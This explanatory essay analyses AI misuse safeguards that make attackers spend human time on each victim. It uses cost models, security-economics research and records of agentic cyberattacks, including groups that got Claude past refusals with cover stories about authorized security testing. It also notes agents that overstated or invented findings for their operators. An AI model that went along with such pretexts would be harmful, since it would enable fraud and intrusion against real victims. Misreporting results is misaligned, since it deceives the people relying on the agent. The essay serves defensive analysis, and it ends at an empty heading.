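# Misuse defenses that limit attackers' human attention instead of blocking capability

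## What it means to limit attention instead of capability

Misuse of an AI model means using it to cause harm on purpose, for instance to write scam messages or break into a company's network. A safeguard is any measure by a developer or service that makes misuse harder, more expensive or riskier. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many add classifiers, which are separate models that read inputs or outputs and flag or block the harmful ones. Most of this work aims to keep harmful help from reaching attackers. Another approach is to assume that some help will get through, and to try to ensure that an attacker still has to spend a person's time on each additional victim.

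This approach accepts some leaks because of jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help that its developer trained it or set it up to refuse. Some jailbreaks bury the request in a very long prompt, and others merely change its style, such as by using odd capitalization. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote that it knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production, more than ten years after researchers first described such attacks. The most useful kind for an attacker is a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests with little or no change. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines it strictly, as a procedure that turns any question into an input that the model answers as fully as it would without safeguards, and that is automatic or trivial for a person to carry out. An attacker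 who has one can therefore get each further answer with little effort.

Agents also reduce the human attention a task takes. An agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps toward a goal without a person directing each step. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives creating files, acting on the web and delegating to other agents as examples of what agents do. The software around the model, called a scaffold, gives it tools, memory, instructions and permission to act. A person typing questions into a chatbot spends a little time on each one, but a person using an agent might spend an afternoon setting it up and then no time on the individual steps, even if there are a thousand of them.

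### Two aims for a safeguard

Suppose an attacker jailbreaks a chatbot and gets it to write one convincing fraudulent email. A safeguard meant to block the capability has then failed, because the model gave help that it should never give. Whether a safeguard meant to limit attention has failed depends on how much of the attacker's time each further email takes. If the next one takes another half hour of coaxing, the attacker may commit one fraud but won't commit ten thousand. The safeguard has failed almost completely if a script can now produce all ten thousand emails.

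A harmful unit is one completed instance of harm, such as one defrauded person, one breached organization or one working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Human effort per unit is the working time the attacker puts into each additional harmful unit. One-off effort is time the attacker spends once, such as on building a tool, and spreads over every later unit. A jailbreak that took a month to find and now runs by itself required a lot of one-off effort but requires almost no effort per unit, so that month matters little for limiting attention.

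Blocking capability is a hard standard to meet, as the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed. Anthropic reported that government, private and internal testers had attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. On June 12 the US government nonetheless put export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A jailbreak technique had prompted the controls, and Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. How much protection that provides depends on the attacker's time. If tries were independent, a 1% leak would mean about a hundred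 tries for one success, which a script can make quickly but which would take much longer for a person who has to write each one by hand or who loses an account along the way.

People who work in security have long thought about how much an attack demands of the attacker. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, from the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), treats vulnerabilities as permanent and describes the defender's job as raising the difficulty, expense and risk of an attack. Its burglary example is close to the idea of limiting attention. Breaking one window is simple, but breaking windows repeatedly brings surveillance, alarms and the police. In remarks reprinted by Communications of the ACM, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic's safeguards research team applied the same reasoning to jailbreaks, saying that requiring enough effort "deters a lot of people".

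Limiting attention may also burden honest users less than blocking capability. Anderljung and Hazell's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* divides misuse into a chain: an attacker gains a capability, uses it to do harm, and then faces consequences. Measures near the start of the chain tend to restrict legitimate use the most. For example, Anthropic sets Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers with a "safety margin" that knowingly blocks some harmless requests. The classifiers also aim to block penetration testing and exploit development, which security professionals do daily and which differ from crime mainly in who does them and with whose permission. A safeguard that required human time for each target would barely affect a tester with one client, but it would hinder a firm that scans thousands of clients by machine, so it would reduce the burden on legitimate use without removing it.

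A defense that limits attackers' attention still allows some attacks to succeed. At best, it holds crime near the level that attackers could manage by hand, so some people will still be harmed by answering a fraudulent email.

### The 2024 argument from query volume

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt with contributions from Buck Shlegeris, presents an early version of the reasoning. They asked how a company that serves a model to customers could prevent catastrophic misuse if jailbreaks kept working about as well as they did on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Their answer depends on how many queries (requests to the model) it takes to cause a given harm.

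For bioweapons, Greenblatt and Shlegeris imagine a small group of people who are not top experts and would get stuck without help. They estimate that getting the equivalent of many hours of expert advice from a model would take at least hundreds of queries, and possibly thousands. Each query gives the developer a chance to notice, so a monitor that misses most bad queries can still catch a user who has to send a hundred of them. They propose removing biology data from the main model's training and offering a separate biology model behind a passport check, at perhaps five times the price. Several automated monitors would watch the biology model, human experts would read perhaps the most suspicious 1% of queries, and anyone caught would be permanently banned and referred to the FBI.

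Cybercrime looks different to them because the labor already exists. Thousands or tens of thousands of people hack for pay, so a model that is not massively superhuman adds to the damage mainly by making their work cheaper. If the goal is to keep damage under $100 million, they suggest, it might be enough to prevent more than 100,000 cybercrime queries. That works out at $1,000 of damage per query, a number that they chose to illustrate the scale and did not measure. The developer could let many single queries slip, have people review something like the most suspicious 0.01%, and estimate the running total of damage. If the estimate grew too large, it could start to demand identity checks. (The whole plan leaves out models that anyone can download.)

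Greenblatt and Shlegeris count queries and rely on monitoring and bans to keep the count down. They do not frame this as a limit on attention, so reading their post as an argument about attackers' time requires a further inference. When a person types each query, a cap on queries is roughly a cap on working hours. An agent breaks that link, since it can send 100,000 queries while its owner sleeps. If anything restores the link, it is the ban, because somebody has to obtain another account, perhaps under another name, before the queries can resume. If attackers automate that too, the developer could still learn something about damage from the query count, but limiting queries would no longer limit anyone's time.

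The reading also fits only the post's cybercrime case, where the queries are spread over many victims and the developer wants to reduce the number of victims. In the bioweapon case, all the hundreds of queries go toward one weapon, and the developer wants to stop it from ever being finished, which is closer to blocking capability by other means.

Both halves depend on assumptions that could fail. In a footnote to the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt allowed that a model might occasionally give such good answers that 1 to 30 queries on bioterrorism would be dangerous, which he doubted but called a possible crux. The assumption about cybercrime has become outdated faster. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's risk framework puts a model at its "Critical" cybersecurity level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many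 hardened systems without human intervention, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, meets that level, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). An average of $1,000 per query is much less informative once a single run can find a new way into well-protected systems.

The same framework gives some support to the attention interpretation. Its lower "High" level covers models that help scale cyber operations through end-to-end automation, according to SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features*. At both levels, OpenAI treats a model's ability to operate without a human as part of the danger.

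### Which harms depend on volume

Limiting attention makes sense where damage grows with the number of harmful units and each unit is, taken alone, something society can absorb. A rough sorting looks like this:

| Harm | One harmful unit | Does limiting attention fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing (deceptive messages that extract passwords or other sensitive data) | One person who gives up a password | Yes. Most people ignore the message, so the sender needs many recipients |
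| Fraud | One defrauded person | Yes. Losses add up victim by victim |
| Opportunistic intrusion | One breached organization | Yes. The attacker takes whichever targets turn out to be weak |
| Mass influence operations | One person reached or persuaded | Yes, but much of the cost lies outside the model |
| Exploit for widely used software | One exploit, or one breached organization | Depends on which of these one counts |
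| Self-spreading malware | One infected machine | No, once the malware is loose |
| Bioweapon attack | One attack | No. One success is a catastrophe |

The easy cases have exceptions. A fraudster seeking one enormous transfer will spend a week on one finance director, so an extra hour of work per victim makes no difference. Influence operations fit for a somewhat different reason than fraud does. Bengio and colleagues point out that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, so a safeguard that makes the text slower to write may not affect the main bottleneck. Checks on social media accounts would probably help more.

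The argument for limiting attention instead of capability does not hold for catastrophic harms. Anderljung and Hazell hold that restrictions on capability are most warranted where the harm is especially severe, where other measures work poorly alone, or where developers can target the restriction well. Clymer and colleagues propose to judge safeguards by how much time an attacker needs to get past them. Hired testers try to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how many they complete and how many hours they spend. The developer then estimates whether a novice with less than $30,000 would put in that much time. This measures the total human effort toward one large harm, not the effort needed for each additional harm. Clymer and colleagues concede a similar limit, that it is difficult to show safeguards are adequate where a few requests can do significant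 harm.

An exploit that works against thousands of targets is harder to classify. Each new exploit could take days of jailbreaking and testing, so the human effort per exploit may be high, but the effort per breached organization is low because that work is done only once. Anthropic ran into this problem in a draft scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks. The scale separately scores how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much human effort it takes to turn into a running attack, and how easily attackers can find it. Graders can then raise the total for one severe output, such as a new critical flaw in widely deployed software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable, so a jailbreak that is useless for repeated attacks can still rank as serious.

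Discovering such flaws therefore belongs with the capabilities to block. Using them is different because someone still has to move through each victim's network, work out what is worth stealing and collect a ransom. Where people do that work, the effort per breached organization stays well above zero. Flaws also lose value once they are known. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that found it before anyone else knew of it would have been severe, but one that finds it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

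Self-spreading malware is a clearer case where limiting attention fails. A worm is designed to copy itself from machine to machine, so after release the attacker spends no effort on each new infection. The worm needs no account that a developer could ban and, unless it calls a model as it spreads, no further queries. Anthropic lists worms and self-spreading mechanisms among the uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block outright, and this reasoning supports that choice. A worm's damage depends on volume at least as much as a phishing campaign's does, so dependence on volume is not enough for limits on attention to work. Each further attack must also pass a point where a defender can demand a person's time, such as a model account, a login page or a bank.

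### Attention, money, computing power and skill

A defense can make money, computing power or skill scarce instead of time, and these are easy to confuse. The fivefold price in the bioweapon plan makes misuse more expensive, but an attacker who earns more from each victim than the queries cost will pay it. Computing power works much like money for anyone who can rent it. Skill is different because one capable person can package it for everybody else. Bengio and colleagues describe underground markets that sell ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware to buyers who could not have built them. A defense that only demands skill may therefore stop many novices while requiring only a one-time effort from the people who supply them.

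Human attention is harder to scale than computing because a person has only so many working hours in a week. An attacker who needs more has to hire people, pay them and trust them not to talk. Well-funded groups can get around the limit this way, but cheaper computing doesn't lower the wages they pay as long as the task needs a person. One way to tell whether a defense limits attention or money is to ask what has to double when the number of victims doubles. It limits attention if people must work twice as many hours, and money if only the computing bill doubles.

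Anthropic's score for human effort shows how easily the categories get mixed. It combines effort with skill at using language models, and it measures what it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack, but not how much effort the hundredth attack takes.

Several mechanisms could put a price in human time on each harmful unit:

- jailbreak resistance, if every new harmful request needs its own handmade jailbreak;
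- rapid patching, which Clymer and colleagues imagine as a daily update, so that yesterday's jailbreak needs replacing;
- monitoring and bans, which, as GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* explains, let a developer respond to a first case of misuse by limiting the next;
- know-your-customer checks, which verify a user's real identity before granting access and so make a replacement account slower to get;
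- limits on agent autonomy, which bring a person back to approve or restart the work;
- defenses at the target, such as a second login step that the attacker has to defeat afresh for each victim;
- checks in the payment chain, which can force a fraudster to deal with each transfer separately.

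## The arithmetic of human effort per harmful unit

A demand for human time deters an attacker only if it is large next to the attacker's other costs, or next to what the attack brings in. For attackers who are after money, a small cost model allows the comparison. It has five quantities:

- w, the value of an hour of the attacker's time, whether that is a helper's wage or what the attacker could earn elsewhere;
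- h, the hours of human work that each attempt takes;
- c, the machine cost of each attempt, which is mostly payment for using an AI model;
- p, the chance that an attempt succeeds;
- V, the money that a success brings in.

One attempt costs wh + c and brings in pV on average, so it pays when

pV > wh + c

Failed attempts cost as much as successful ones. An attacker who succeeds once in twelve tries has to pay for all twelve, and in general a success costs

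(wh + c) / p

If each attempt takes h of human effort and succeeds with probability p, the average human effort per harmful unit is h/p. A safeguard can raise it by making each attempt require more human time or by making more attempts fail. If h is zero, h/p stays at zero however low p gets, and extra failures only add to the attacker's computing costs.

Time also sets a limit that has nothing to do with price. Suppose an attacker has H hours available and spends F of them on one-off effort. The remaining hours allow (H − F)/h attempts, and so on average at most

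p(H − F) / h

successes. The wage does not appear here. Someone whose time is worth $3 an hour instead of $30 can attack more cheaply but has no more hours in the month.

### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative, but two come from a real campaign in which one operator used a program called Cairn to direct AI agents against online stores. The operator tried more than 1,200 websites and breached sites belonging to over 100 companies, and a researcher estimated that the model use cost about $5,000, according to EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026). Dividing these figures gives a cost per attempt (c) of about $4.17 and a success rate (p) of about 1 in 12. Both are rough, and the attacker's exposed dashboards had no usage totals to check the spending against. The $30 wage, the 160 working hours a month and the times in the first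 column are assumptions.

| Human time per attempt | Cost per success | Human effort per success | Successes one person can reach in a month | Model bill for that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $2,930 | 96 hours | 1 or 2 | $83 |
| 1 hour | $410 | 12 hours | 13 | $667 |
| 10 minutes | $110 | 2 hours | 80 | $4,000 |
| 1 minute | $56 | 12 minutes | 800 | $40,000 |
| None | $50 | None | No limit from labor | Depends on the number of attempts |

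If each attempt takes an hour of human work, a breach costs eight times as much as it would with no human work, and one person can manage only about 13 a month. If each attempt takes a minute, a breach costs only $6 more than it would with no human work, and one person can manage 800 a month. Small delays, such as a puzzle that takes a person 60 seconds to solve, would therefore barely affect this attacker.

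Human time costs more than machine time once each attempt takes more than c/w hours of human work, here a little over eight minutes. Small frictions have even less effect when the attacker's model budget is limited. An attacker with $5,000 to spend on models can afford 1,200 attempts. At five minutes each, they take 100 hours, which fits easily into the month. If that attacker works alone and has no other use for the time, the five minutes will not prevent any attempts.

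The amount of friction needed to make an attacker give up depends on V, the amount a breach earns. If a breach earns $500, an attempt is worth about $42 on average, which covers the machine cost and 75 minutes of work. If a breach earns $100, an attempt covers the machine cost and only about eight minutes of work. If cheaper models cut c, the machine cost per attempt, to a tenth of its value, a fully automated breach would cost $5 and one with a minute of work per attempt would cost $11. The minute would account for more than half of the $11, but that total would still deter few criminals.

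The model simplifies by treating p as fixed. A person who studies a target for an hour may well get in more often than an agent working alone. If that hour raised the chance of success from 1 in 12 to 1 in 2, a breach would cost about $68, still more than the $50 for an automated one. Spending the hour would make sense mainly when good targets are scarce or unusually rich. Even when labor sets no limit, the attacker can still run out of money, vulnerable stores or accounts for running the models.

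### Why one-off effort fades

Suppose the attacker first spends 80 hours building a tool. At $30 an hour, that work is worth $2,400, or $24 per breach over 100 breaches and 24 cents per breach over 10,000. The 80 hours also take up half the time available for attacks in the first month, but only about 4% of a year of 1,920 working hours.

The effort of building a tool matters more when the attacker has to keep rebuilding it. If a tool takes F hours to build and stops working after n successes, building it adds F/n hours to each success. Eighty hours of work for every 20 breaches is four hours per breach, so the lifetime of a jailbreak matters as much as the difficulty of finding it. This effort also matters more when a tool works on only a few victims, as with an exploit for a program that hardly anyone uses.

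### The ceiling on speed-up

Suppose a breach used to take L hours of human work, and automation takes over all but a share s of it. Each breach now takes sL hours, so a person working H hours a month can carry out H/(sL) breaches instead of H/L. Output per person has grown by a factor of 1/s. If 10% of the original labor stays human, output can grow at most tenfold, and if 1% does, at most a hundredfold. Computer engineers use the same reasoning, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much extra processors can speed up a program when part of it can't run in parallel.

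Output grows most when the last of the human work is automated. Automating half of the work doubles output, but going from 90% automated to 99% multiplies it by ten, although it removes only 9% of the original labor. In the example, a breach that took 12 hours of human work would take 72 minutes at 90% automation, for about 130 breaches a month, and around seven minutes at 99%, for about 1,300. A defender who can protect only a few human steps should therefore worry more about whether those steps will stay human than about how much of an attack AI already does.

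Actual growth may fall short of the ceiling because agents may fail more often than people did. Supervising them is also human work, so it has to be counted in s. But the ceiling applies to one person's output. Attacks that take less human effort can attract more attackers, so the total number of victims may grow by more than a factor of 1/s.

The ceiling also depends on how much labor the job took originally. Keeping 10% of that labor protects people if the job took twelve hours, but not if it took a spammer a fraction of a second per recipient.

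### Why most people escape most attacks

Security economists studied this arithmetic well before language models mattered. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research tried to explain why only a small fraction of the internet's nearly two billion users seemed to come to harm each year, though many neglected even basic precautions. His explanation distinguishes scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which require work on each person. Once the infrastructure is in place, sending ten million phishing emails instead of five million takes negligible extra time and money, according to *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's report on Herley's talk.

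An attacker who has to work on each victim reaches far fewer people than a spammer does, so the attacker needs victims who are worth more than average and has to be able to identify them. Wealth and fame are so concentrated that the vast majority of users don't qualify. Attacking these users would lower the attacker's average return, so they never face a targeted attack, however weak their passwords are.

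Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, defines C(N) as the cost of attacking N people and calls an attack scalable if C(2N) is much smaller than 2·C(N), and non-scalable if the cost rises in proportion to N. Only a minority of attack types are scalable by this test. Any attack that cannot be fully automated fails it, including spear-phishing, in which the attacker writes to a particular person using facts about that person's life. In the cost model, h stays above zero for these attacks. A drawback of scalable attacks is that a message sent to millions of people alerts defenders and rival criminals.

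Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that many people are safe from attacks that would work on them, because an attacker who goes after people en masse has to make a profit across all of them, including those on whom the attack fails. Their example is a bank account that opens to anyone who knows the name of the owner's dog. The trick will work now and then, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the names are worth. The common belief that a person is only as safe as their weakest defense holds for someone whom an attacker has already singled out, but not for the targets of a mass attack.

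Breaking into a bank account is often easier than getting money out of it. Herley points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they notice them. A thief with stolen passwords therefore needs "money mules", people who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on in a form that the bank can't reverse. Each mule can be used only once or twice, so the supply of mules limits the thefts more than the supply of passwords does. Herley cites anecdotal accounts of stolen credentials selling for fractions of a penny on the dollar.

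Work of this kind comes after the success, so the model needs another term. If each success takes m further hours, it costs an extra wm, and human effort per success becomes h/p + m. Two hours of such work would limit even a fully automated attacker in the example to 80 paid breaches a month, at $110 each. Ten minutes on every attempt would have the same effect, because twelve attempts at ten minutes each add up to two hours. A demand on every attempt can therefore be smaller than one that comes only after a success, because it also applies to the failures.

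### The Nigerian scammer's problem

Email fraudsters who offer a share of a hidden fortune often claim to be writing from Nigeria, which many readers immediately recognize as a sign of a scam. On a website that collects such emails, 51% of the emails named Nigeria and another 34% named another West African country. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that the absurdity helps scammers by saving them labor.

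Sending the first email takes almost no effort. Most of the work begins when someone answers, because the scammer then has to keep up a long correspondence, sometimes with phone calls. If that person goes along for two weeks and then asks a sensible relative, the scammer has earned nothing for the time. An outlandish email keeps such people from replying. A more believable one would bring in more replies and probably more paying victims, but Herley expects it would earn less overall.

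Herley's condition for profit matches the one above. Let d be the share of people who would end up paying, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of pursuing one person. Pursuing everybody pays only if

d > C / (G + C)

If one person in a hundred would pay, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost. (G already has the cost taken out, so G + C corresponds to V, d to p, and C to wh + c.)

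Most scammers cannot meet that condition, so they have to choose whom to pursue, and their mistakes lose them money. In one of Herley's examples, a success earns nine times what a wasted attempt costs, and the attacker can tell a person who would pay from one who wouldn't 90% of the time. When one person in ten would pay, the attacker profits most by pursuing about 82% of those who would. When only one in a hundred would pay, that share falls to 34%. A tenfold drop in possible victims therefore reduces actual victims almost 24-fold. The attacker ignores the rest because finding them would mean wasting time on too many people who wouldn't pay.

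Herley concluded from this that defenders could flood scammers with plausible replies that lead nowhere, as some hobbyists already did by hand. Where victims are very rare, making them ten times rarer this way could cut the number the attacker finds more than a thousandfold.

In the same formula, lowering the cost of a wasted attempt affects the attacker's best strategy in much the same way as making victims more common, so cheaper attempts undo the protection that rarity gives. If one person in a hundred would pay, and a language model took over the correspondence and cut its cost tenfold with the gain unchanged, the attacker's best strategy would go after about 80% of the possible victims instead of 34%. The scammer would also have less reason to deter skeptics by mentioning Nigeria, since answering them would no longer take up the scammer's time.

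### When tailored attacks on ordinary people start to pay

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for cybercrime in general. Attackers have usually had to choose between putting a great deal of work into one target, such as a bank, and using the same crude method on millions of people, because tailoring an attack to each person took too much labor. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to remove the need to choose.

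Their economic model multiplies the profit from each victim by the number of victims, then subtracts the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit for it. That work is done once, however many victims there are, which explains why attackers concentrate on popular software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to build than one for a program with ten million, but not a thousand times cheaper. If a model could find simple flaws for a few dollars, programs with hardly any users would become worth attacking, and many of them contain easy flaws because nobody has looked for them.

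To test the idea, Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked every report by hand and confirmed 19, three of them high-severity. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw. They thought this was too expensive for criminals at the time, since companies with millions of users paid an average bounty of only $501 for similar flaws.

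The $270 does not include checking the reports. If each report had taken an hour to check at $30 an hour, the checking would have cost $1,620, six times the model bill, and each serious flaw would have taken 18 hours of human work. Carlini and colleagues expected this cost to fall close to zero once models could confirm their own findings. They also argue that errors matter less in crime than in most other work, because an attacker loses only 10% of the value if a model's mistakes make 10% of attempts fail. That is true when the failures take up no human time, but an attacker who has to sort good results from bad by hand spends time on the failures too, as the scammer does.

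After a break-in, ordinary ransomware encrypts the victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, whoever the victim is. A language model could instead read everything on the machine and work out what that particular person would pay to keep private. The researchers tried this on the Enron emails, a public collection of about half a million messages from 150 employees of the collapsed energy company. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe everyone each employee corresponded with, and from one man's mail it correctly inferred an affair with a coworker. Processing the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars, again too much for routine use. Cheaper models could already handle simpler searches. For $60 to $100, one found over 600 passwords in the collection with more than 95% precision, while a conventional tool costing $1.50 found just over 300 with slightly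 under 70%.

Another test came closer to removing the human work on each target. Attackers who break into a web server usually copy the database and leave, because changing the login code to record passwords requires understanding how that particular site works. A moderately skilled programmer could perhaps make that change on one server in an afternoon, but not on a thousand. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running as an agent, made it on five different kinds of server from a single set of instructions. It failed to restart one server, but the password recording worked on all five.

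These results date from May 2025, and the reasons for thinking such attacks impractical have weakened since. Carlini and colleagues assumed that models were worse than experts at finding and exploiting flaws. That assumption is hard to maintain now that OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity. They also expected prices to fall, noting that GPT-4o mini found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of the price. The Cairn campaign spent about $50 on model use per breached company, which suggests that at least some automated break-ins are now cheap enough to run in bulk, though it is less clear how much they earn.

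Carlini and colleagues treat time and money as interchangeable in their model, which they call simplistic. This assumption hides the value of limiting attention. It works for the cost of an attempt, where an hour is worth w dollars, but it leaves out the cap on successes, which does not depend on the wage.

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that automates more of the attack. Once it is running on a victim's computer, a language model surveys the machine, picks out sensitive files, writes the code to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and composes a ransom note that refers to what it found, without further input from the attacker. Raz and colleagues argue that criminal groups could then profitably attack lower-value targets that were previously uneconomical. However, the prototype starts from a machine that the attacker has already infected, and Raz and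 colleagues do not model negotiation or payment. If a person still has to bargain with each victim and move the money, m remains well above zero, and the hours people spend before and after the automated stage still limit output.

### Experts disagree most about quantities

Estimates of how far AI has loosened these limits in practice vary widely. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) broke the yearly damage from a type of attack into four factors: how many actors try it, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a success does. For one type of attack, they asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI of various strengths would change each factor. The experts gave their estimates, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator, and then estimated again.

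The experts' answers varied much more for quantities (the number of actors, the number of attempts and the size of the harm) than for chances of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a number of attempts has no upper limit. But operational limits such as working hours also hold down the number of attempts per actor, which corresponds to (H − F)/h in the cost model. An expert who thinks people still have to choose targets, fix failures and collect money will expect AI to raise this number by a modest multiple, while one who thinks agents can do all of that has no obvious upper limit to apply. The spread also widened as the experts considered AI that could solve harder test problems, which is where one would expect views about the remaining human work to matter most.

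Murray and colleagues also asked language models playing experts the same questions. The models' estimates of the chances of success were close to the human ones, but their estimates of quantities often implied a much smaller effect from AI. Across nine types of attack, eight of them estimated only by language models, no single factor accounted for most of the added risk. AI seemed to help attackers both make more attempts and succeed more often. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The direction of the effect still matters, because a higher p reduces human effort per success even when every attempt takes as long as before. If agents doubled the chance of success in the one-hour case, an attacker would need six hours per breach instead of twelve, with no further automation.

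## How much human effort recorded AI attacks have taken

The cost model needs a value for h, the hours of human work that go into each attempt. Investigators can seldom supply one because they rarely see how attackers spend their time. But they often know what the attacker told the agents to do, how many targets the agents tried, how many they broke into and how long the campaign lasted. These details put an upper limit on the human effort, because someone working alone on a three-week campaign cannot have spent more than three weeks on it.

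The main recorded cases, roughly in order of date, are these:

| Case | What people did | Targets tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, mid-2025 | Wrote standing instructions and directed the intrusions | Thousands of possible entry points | At least 17 organizations potentially affected |
| Chinese espionage (GTG-1002), September 2025 | Chose targets and approved key steps | About 30 organizations | A handful of breaches |
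| Russian espionage (GTG-20006), reported September 2026 | Chose each target and adjusted the agents' instructions | Over 20 organizations | Mail stolen from at least eight |
| Political hacking by one activist, spring 2026 | Built the tools and ran the agents | 42 organizations | Access to at least 14 |
| Credential theft, second quarter of 2026 | Assembled the agents and their instructions | Unknown | Thousands of credentials in under six hours |
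| Cairn, September and October 2026 | Wrote under 100 Chinese characters of instructions | Over 1,200 websites | Over 100 companies breached, for about $5,000 |
| Artex, 2026 | Set the objectives | 292 objectives | No money gained |
| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Set up the system | French websites | Unattended attacks, from finding flaws to using them |

These operations were all detected and considered worth publishing, so they show what attackers have managed to do with agents but are a poor guide to what the average attacker does.

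### Two campaigns from 2025

In mid-2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from organizations and threaten to publish it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organizations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal gave the agent a file of preferred methods and a cover story about authorized security testing. The agent scanned thousands of possible entry points, worked inside the networks, chose what to steal, studied the victims' finances to set ransom amounts and drafted the ransom notes.

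Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) compares these intrusions with a later case and reports that a person still directed them. If that person worked alone for 160 hours in the month, they spent an average of at most a little over nine hours on each of the 17 victims. The average could be much lower, or somewhat higher if they worked nights.

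No realistic demand on this attacker's time would have made the crime unprofitable. The ransom notes asked for between $75,000 and $500,000. If a single victim out of 17 paid the smallest of these sums, the takings would average about $4,400 per victim, enough to cover 147 hours of work at $30 an hour. More work per victim could still have reduced the damage, because at 40 hours each the month would have had room for only four. (Anthropic reports the demands but no payments, so the criminal may have earned nothing.)

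The later case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group attacked about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Its members chose the targets and got Claude to take part by posing as employees of security firms. The agents then worked largely alone, but they needed a person's permission at a few points, such as before attacking a system they had studied, before using stolen passwords to go further, and before deciding which data to take. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

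Two timings from the campaign are more useful than that percentage for estimating human effort. In one example, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, the agents spent two to six hours going through a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to keep. Even at ten minutes each, approving attacks on all 30 targets would have taken one person five hours, so the time needed for approvals cannot explain why the group got into so few of them.

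The agents' mistakes probably took up more of the operators' time. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims carefully. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In the cost model, this checking is part of h.

If people keep 10% to 20% of the work, the formula for the ceiling on speed-up limits growth in output per person to five- to tenfold. The true ceiling may be lower because agents can run long, fruitless searches that a person would never start, so doing 80% of the work in a campaign is not the same as replacing 80% of the labor it would once have taken. Anthropic also inferred these shares from the volume and timing of requests to Claude, so it could not observe some of the human effort, including any work by the other teams to which the group seems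 to have handed its access.

### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for patterns across 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the apparent threat from the actor, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm.

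Of the 832 people, 69% used the model for the one-off work of developing tools, mostly malware. Only 54 of them, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, which an attacker has to repeat for every victim. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56, compared with 47 for the whole group, and no other technique was as strong a marker of a high-risk actor.

The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 and used 30 techniques, which was more than the median of 16 but fewer than several low-risk accounts used. Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration set GTG-1002 apart, because the group had built a scaffold in which agents linked the stages of an attack and decided for themselves what to do next.

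The cost model gives a reason to expect orchestration to matter more than the number of techniques. An attacker who knows 30 techniques and applies them by hand still has to spend time on every victim, while one who knows ten and has a scaffold to run them may not. But the evidence is weaker than a sample of 832 suggests, because the case for orchestration rests mainly on one actor. The catalogue has no category for orchestration, so the study could not count it across the other accounts as it did techniques. The score also rises with the model's contribution by design, so attackers who hand over more of their work will tend to score higher.

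The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also found that users relied on the model less to build tools and more to operate inside networks, so attackers may have started to automate the part of the work that limits how many victims they can reach.

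### Operators who stayed in charge

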